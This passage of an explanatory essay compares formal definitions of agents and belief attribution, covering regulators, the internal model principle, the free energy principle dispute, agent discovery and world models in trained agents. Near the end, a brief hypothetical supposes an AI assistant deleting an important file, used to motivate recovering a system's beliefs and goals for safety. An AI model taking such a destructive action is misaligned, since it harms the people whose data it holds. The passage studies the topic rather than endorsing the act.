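The theorem states that a set is a regulating set exactly when the beliefs it gives update consistently, at least one of them is non-empty, and each of them lies within the goal. As before, a consistent update may lose information but must not rule out anything that the evidence leaves open.

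Most of the proof concerns consistency:

1. Suppose the regulator is in state x and the environment is in state y, and the belief at x allows y. By construction, this means that the pair (x, y) is in the regulating set.
2. The regulator acts, the environment moves to y′ and returns sensor value s, and the regulator moves to x′.
3. The system never leaves the regulating set, so (x′, y′) is in it too. In terms of beliefs, this means that the belief at x′ allows y′.
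4. For a given x and s, the environment states y′ that can arise in this way are exactly those that an ideal reasoner would still consider possible. The belief at x′ therefore contains the ideal new belief, which is what consistency requires.

Each step also works in reverse. The other two conditions translate directly. A non-empty regulating set gives at least one non-empty belief, and a regulating set inside the good set gives beliefs inside the goal.

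The proof is short because, as Virgo and colleagues put it, the beliefs and goals are the two sets "in disguise". The theorem shows that describing the regulator's behaviour in terms of dynamics is equivalent to describing the same behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. It does not reveal an overlooked mechanism inside the regulator.

The belief description is also narrower than everyday talk about goals. Every belief lies within the goal, so a regulator with a non-empty belief always believes that it is succeeding. The largest regulating set does not describe the thermostat while it heats a room from 15 degrees. A POMDP can handle such a case because its rewards can make a bad situation worth escaping.

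The good set can restrict the regulator's own states instead of the environment's. We can therefore interpret an animal that keeps its own temperature steady as having beliefs about its surroundings, even if its goal concerns only its body.

### The doorstop and the detective

A doorstop holds a door open by staying where it is. It has only one state, and it is a good regulator if the environment never leaves some regulating set of states while the doorstop is there. The theorem then implies that the doorstop has a model. This sounds like a refutation, since nobody would say that a doorstop has beliefs about doors.

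Virgo and colleagues accept the result and reply that the model is trivial. The attributed belief may be a complicated set of possibilities, but the doorstop has only one state, so the belief never changes. In effect, the attributed belief is that the world is in the regulating set and will still be there at the next step. They see no need to take this interpretation seriously. A detective is at the other extreme. She questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and what she does next depends on what she has learned. One would expect the beliefs attributed to her to change with the evidence and reflect what she knows about the case.

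The thermostat is closer to the doorstop, but it cannot have a trivial model of this kind. If both of its states carried the same belief, that belief would include some highest possible temperature. With the heating on, the room would become one degree warmer than the belief allowed. To keep this room's temperature within bounds, the thermostat needs a state that carries some information about the temperature. The theorem is more informative here than the doorstop example suggests, because the goal and the environment together rule out the trivial interpretations that every machine otherwise has.

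This also counters Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model, since a carpenter can make a doorstop without one. Virgo and colleagues say that the non-trivial cases arise when a system is closely "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't offer a measure of this. Their theorem can distinguish a belief that changes from one that never does, but it can't show where the thermostat falls between the doorstop and the detective.

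### The internal model principle

Control engineers have their own version of Conant and Ashby's idea, the internal model principle. It holds that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that can cancel out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. In their paper on this principle, Baltieri and colleagues, who include Biehl, Capucci and Virgo, set out what one standard version assumes:

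- The controller can fully observe the plant, which is the system it controls.
- From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once it is there, the controller runs without reacting to its inputs.
- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

They call the third assumption quite strong, because a controller that has to hold something within a margin despite noise must keep reacting. They find the fourth hard to motivate. Without it, the controller still models the whole system, including itself, rather than just the environment.

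Baltieri and colleagues prove that any controller with a model in this sense also has a consistent interpretation in terms of sets of possibilities. This interpretation is limited because its beliefs change over time but don't depend on observations, and no two different beliefs overlap. The same is true for the thermostat's small regulating set, where the room alternates between 20 and 21 degrees. The thermostat could switch on and off there with its sensor unplugged, and its two beliefs have no temperature in common. Under the largest regulating set, the beliefs overlap and the thermostat needs its sensor to stay within bounds.

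The later theorem on regulators covers both cases. It doesn't require full observation, so it applies to a thermostat that can only detect whether the room has reached 21 degrees.

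## Where rival definitions of an agent disagree with Biehl's

A vending machine passes Biehl and Virgo's test for solving some decision problem, while a chess computer with a one-in-a-trillion fault fails it. Other researchers would judge both cases the opposite way. They disagree with Biehl's group about what attributing beliefs to a system has to achieve, whether it requires looking inside the system, whether the beliefs must be about the system's real surroundings, and whether the system's history matters.

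### Consistency or better prediction

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's test of useful prediction into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two kinds of description. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. The observer starts by giving each kind a probability of one half, then updates by Bayes' rule as the system acts.

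One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current board, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

"Agents and Devices" tested its method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with some chance of a wrong move at each step.

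| Path | More probable description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

Biehl and Virgo's definition leads to a different conclusion about the 66-step path. If the POMDP's model is the real grid and its goal is to reach that balloon as soon as possible, a machine that wastes even one step does not solve it. The machine might solve some other POMDP, such as one in which it is wrong about where the walls are, but nearly solving this one does not count. Orseau and colleagues' method tolerates such errors, which is an advantage because animals and computer programs make mistakes all the time.

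However, their verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. On another path, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. When the observer allowed for changes of goal, the odds were about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. Otherwise, they were about a trillion to 1 that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this, since they call the result a subjective probability.

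The problem remains even if every possible computer program counts as a device. One of those programs can compute how to pursue a goal, so the description of an agent as a device never has to be much longer than its description as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, but everything may then look like an agent, so they also propose a penalty on goals.

Biehl and Virgo avoid these choices by assuming that the observer already knows how the machine works, which they admit is a strong assumption. Such an observer cannot improve her predictions by attributing beliefs and goals to the machine. She can still check whether a particular set of beliefs and goals fits it, but many sets fit, and the check doesn't identify which one is worth using.

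### Inside the machine or only its behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system only by the probabilities of its outputs after each possible history, without using internal states. An observer attributes to the system an imagined environment and an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of achieving success at least once. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

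This approach can be used on a system even when nobody can look inside it. It also allows for limited abilities, because one can compare a system only with others that have the same limits. Suppose a driver needs the second exit but can never remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never turns, she misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gets her home a quarter of the time, which is the best anyone with her memory can do. Biehl and Virgo's definition excludes her because it requires the best action for each belief and makes no allowance for a poor memory.

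The two approaches also disagree about two lamps that are always on. One contains the counter from the coin example, which does not affect its light, and the other is empty. Both receive the same +1 and −1 inputs. On Biehl and Virgo's account, the first lamp can have changing beliefs about which coin is in use, while the second has only one state and so only one belief. McGregor and colleagues treat the lamps as identical. If staying on is the best action whichever coin is in use, an observer may attribute the same changing beliefs to both, even though the empty lamp cannot store them.

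Beliefs attributed from behaviour can also change even when the agent has learned nothing new. Suppose a castaway is 90 per cent sure that a ship is to the east, and otherwise it is to the west. She fires a flare to the east, which the ship will see if it is there, but she gets no reply either way. She only has to be seen once, and if the ship is in the east it has already seen her, so her second flare should go west. She therefore acts as though she were certain that the ship is in the west, even though the odds are still nine to one against it.

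McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding update "value-laden filtering". It accounts for the inputs and assumes that success has not happened yet. They show that, for a system with unlimited abilities, one can always restore ordinary Bayesian filtering by changing the attributed environment so that success can happen only once.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that a behaviour is the only optimal one for some attributed environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each behaviour in it. For any deterministic behaviour, one can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. They see this result as a challenge for anyone who, like Orseau and colleagues, wants to tell agents from other systems by watching them.

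The challenge is serious only if all goals count equally. "Make exactly these moves" is usually a much longer description than "reach the blue balloon", so a method that favours short descriptions can prefer the balloon goal. McGregor and colleagues concede that they cannot yet say which attributions are more useful, although this was central to Dennett's idea. Biehl commented on a draft of the first paper but has no known published reply to it. Virgo has worked on both approaches and treats them as parts of one research programme.

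### Real surroundings or an assumed model

Under Karl Friston's free energy principle, the model comes from the system's actual surroundings, so an observer cannot invent a world for the system to have beliefs about. The theory is also designed for systems with continuous noise, where the exact consistency equation tends to leave only trivial interpretations.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, examined the version that Friston published in 2013. It divides a system's variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones. External and internal variables influence each other only through the sensory and active ones, which form a "Markov blanket" between them. The whole system also has to settle into a steady state, with a fixed long-run probability p* for each combination of values. The argument then has six steps:

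1. Describe the system's average motion in terms of the slope of ln p*, so that it partly climbs towards more probable states and partly circles around them.
2. Describe the motion of the internal and active variables using only the slopes in their own directions.
3. Attach a belief q(ψ | λ) about the external variables ψ to each internal state λ. Then describe the same motion as a descent on the free energy F = −ln p*(s, a, λ) + D, where s and a are the sensory and active variables. D measures the gap between q and the ideal belief, p*(ψ | s, a, λ).
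4. Since steps 2 and 3 describe the same motion, conclude that D does not change with the internal or active variables.
5. Conclude that D is zero, so q is the ideal belief.
6. Interpret the internal states as having solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Biehl and colleagues show that steps 2, 3 and 5 do not hold in general. Their counterexample to step 5 has four variables in a row: external, sensory, active and internal. Each one tends to return to zero, is pushed by half the value of each neighbour, and is disturbed by noise. The ideal belief about the external variable is a bell curve centred on half the sensory variable's value, with a variance of 1.

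Now attach the same belief to every internal state, a bell curve with the same variance centred on some fixed number μ. The gap is

D = ½ (μ − s/2)²

The active and internal variables do not appear in this formula, so step 4 holds. But D is not zero. If μ is 0 and s is 10, the ideal belief is centred on 5 and the gap is 12.5. The gap grows without limit as s increases. The first four steps can therefore all succeed with a trivial interpretation, in which the belief never changes.

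Step 3 fails in an even simpler system, where the active variable pushes the external one and the internal variable is connected to nothing. The ideal belief depends on the active variable, but the internal variable carries no information about that variable. The gap therefore changes with the active variable whatever beliefs one attaches to the internal states, so no suitable q exists.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to the critique within weeks. They wrote of its observations that "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They explained that the principle covers only Markov blankets that arise because each variable is influenced by only some of the others, and acknowledged that early versions had not made this explicit.

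They also argued that the size of D does not matter, because the motion depends on the slope of the free energy, and adding a constant does not change that slope. Finally, they said that the beliefs belong to the average internal state for given values of the sensory and active variables. The system then looks like a Bayesian reasoner only on average.

The argument about slopes defends the equations of motion, but it does not resolve the problem with the beliefs. In the four-variable example, the attributed belief stays the same however much the evidence changes, and it is hard to see why this should count as inference.

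The appeal to averages is a bigger change. In the 2021 version of their critique, Biehl and colleagues call it a different proposal to which their counterexamples do not apply, but they doubt that it supports the original interpretation. The average internal state is calculated from the sensory and active variables, so it is unclear why the belief should be attributed to the internal states. In the four-variable example, moreover, the average internal state is a/2, while the ideal belief depends on s. If s changes and a does not, the ideal belief changes but the average internal state stays the same, so it cannot represent that belief.

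Biehl's later work does not need the steady state that Friston's free energy principle assumes, because it treats the model as part of the interpretation. For example, with the coin that gives +1 with probability 0.6, the counter drifts upwards forever, so the free energy principle does not apply. The consistent interpretation with false beliefs still applies. Virgo and colleagues suggest that separating the model from the real environment might even remove the need for the steady-state assumption in Friston's theory.

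The dispute over the free energy principle has continued without Biehl. Aguilera and colleagues made another technical critique in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). Ramstead and Sakthivadivel replied in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), disputing parts of the critique but crediting the discussion around it with improving the theory. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a former student of Friston's, describes the principle as "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations when the student first worked on it.

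### Whether history matters

None of these definitions depends on how a system came to behave as it does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) think this often matters. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Aiming right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and aiming left 30 per cent. The cheese is then moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse gets a chance to learn this. If it starts aiming left, it passes the test.

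Further experiments show the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turned such experiments into an algorithm that finds a system's decisions and goals. They prove it correct under demanding assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally and that the experimenter can freely change how the variables affect each other.

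A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it well, but it would not change shape for a wider pipe. A thermostat also fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only when they include the process that created it. They take the same view of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished program generally does not.

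Suppose such a finished program solves a POMDP exactly. For Biehl and Virgo, it is an agent relative to that POMDP, even if its code came together by accident. For Kenton and colleagues, the program on its own is usually not an agent. The two definitions can agree if the program's model leaves open what its actions do. For example, a thermostat whose model allowed for the possibility that its heater was a cooler could use the temperature to find out which it was and change its behavior.

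Biehl and Virgo mention the difference but leave a detailed comparison for later. Each definition seems suited to a different job. Predicting what a training process will produce in a new environment requires Kenton and colleagues' kind of experiment, but someone who receives a finished program with no record of its training can only study the program.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also object that Biehl and his co-authors do not explain how a successful regulator arises. They credit the work on interpretation maps with connecting a system's internal dynamics to an observer's description of it, but consider it mainly descriptive because it starts with a regulator that already works. In their view, living things generate their own goals by maintaining themselves, while artificial systems serve goals that somebody else has set. They therefore count training against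 a program's agency, whereas Kenton and colleagues think much of that agency comes from training.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition because the definition depends on what a system does and not on whether the system has experiences.

### Searching a trained network for beliefs and goals

Biehl and Virgo briefly describe an agent-discovery algorithm of their own, which would take a Moore machine and search for a POMDP that the machine solves. They do not supply the algorithm, but one would be useful for AI safety. Suppose an AI assistant deletes an important file. It may have wanted the file gone, or it may have believed that there was a backup. Telling it that there was no backup would help only in the second case. An algorithm that recovered both the assistant's beliefs and its goals could help distinguish the two cases.

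Biehl's definition is hard to apply to trained neural networks. It requires exact Bayesian updating, but the networks that Piotrowski and colleagues studied did only a partial version of it. It also requires every action to be optimal, so a network that plays superb chess but makes one mistake does not count as solving the problem of winning at chess. Approximate versions of both requirements would need a principled limit on how much error to allow.

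Even with a perfect network, too many answers would fit, which is the third obstacle. For a deterministic machine, one answer is always the goal of doing exactly what it does, as with the vending machine. A reward that is the same for all actions in all states is no more informative, since it makes every policy optimal. The search would need some way to rank its answers, perhaps by favouring simple goals as Orseau and colleagues do. McGregor and colleagues think that inferring a system's beliefs and goals together from its behaviour alone would probably take too much computation. Access to the internal states would add constraints, but a large network has an enormous number of possible states.

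Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, made the problem easier by supplying the goals themselves. They consider an agent that can fully observe its environment and accepts instructions made up of as many as n steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They then give it a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first action reveals which goal it is better placed to achieve, and many such choices together reveal how probable different events are. If an action really leads to some result with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

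√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065 when n is 101, and about 0.0065 when n is 10,001. An agent that can follow long instructions must therefore have learned a good model of its environment, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve in a single step.

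This result does not require exact updating or optimal action, and only one model is correct because it has to match the real environment. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends it to settings closer to a POMDP. But the method relies on the agent being competent, so an AI system with badly mistaken beliefs about what its actions do would probably fail too many goals for the guarantee to apply. Biehl and Virgo's search could in principle find those beliefs, since it does not assume that the machine's model is true.
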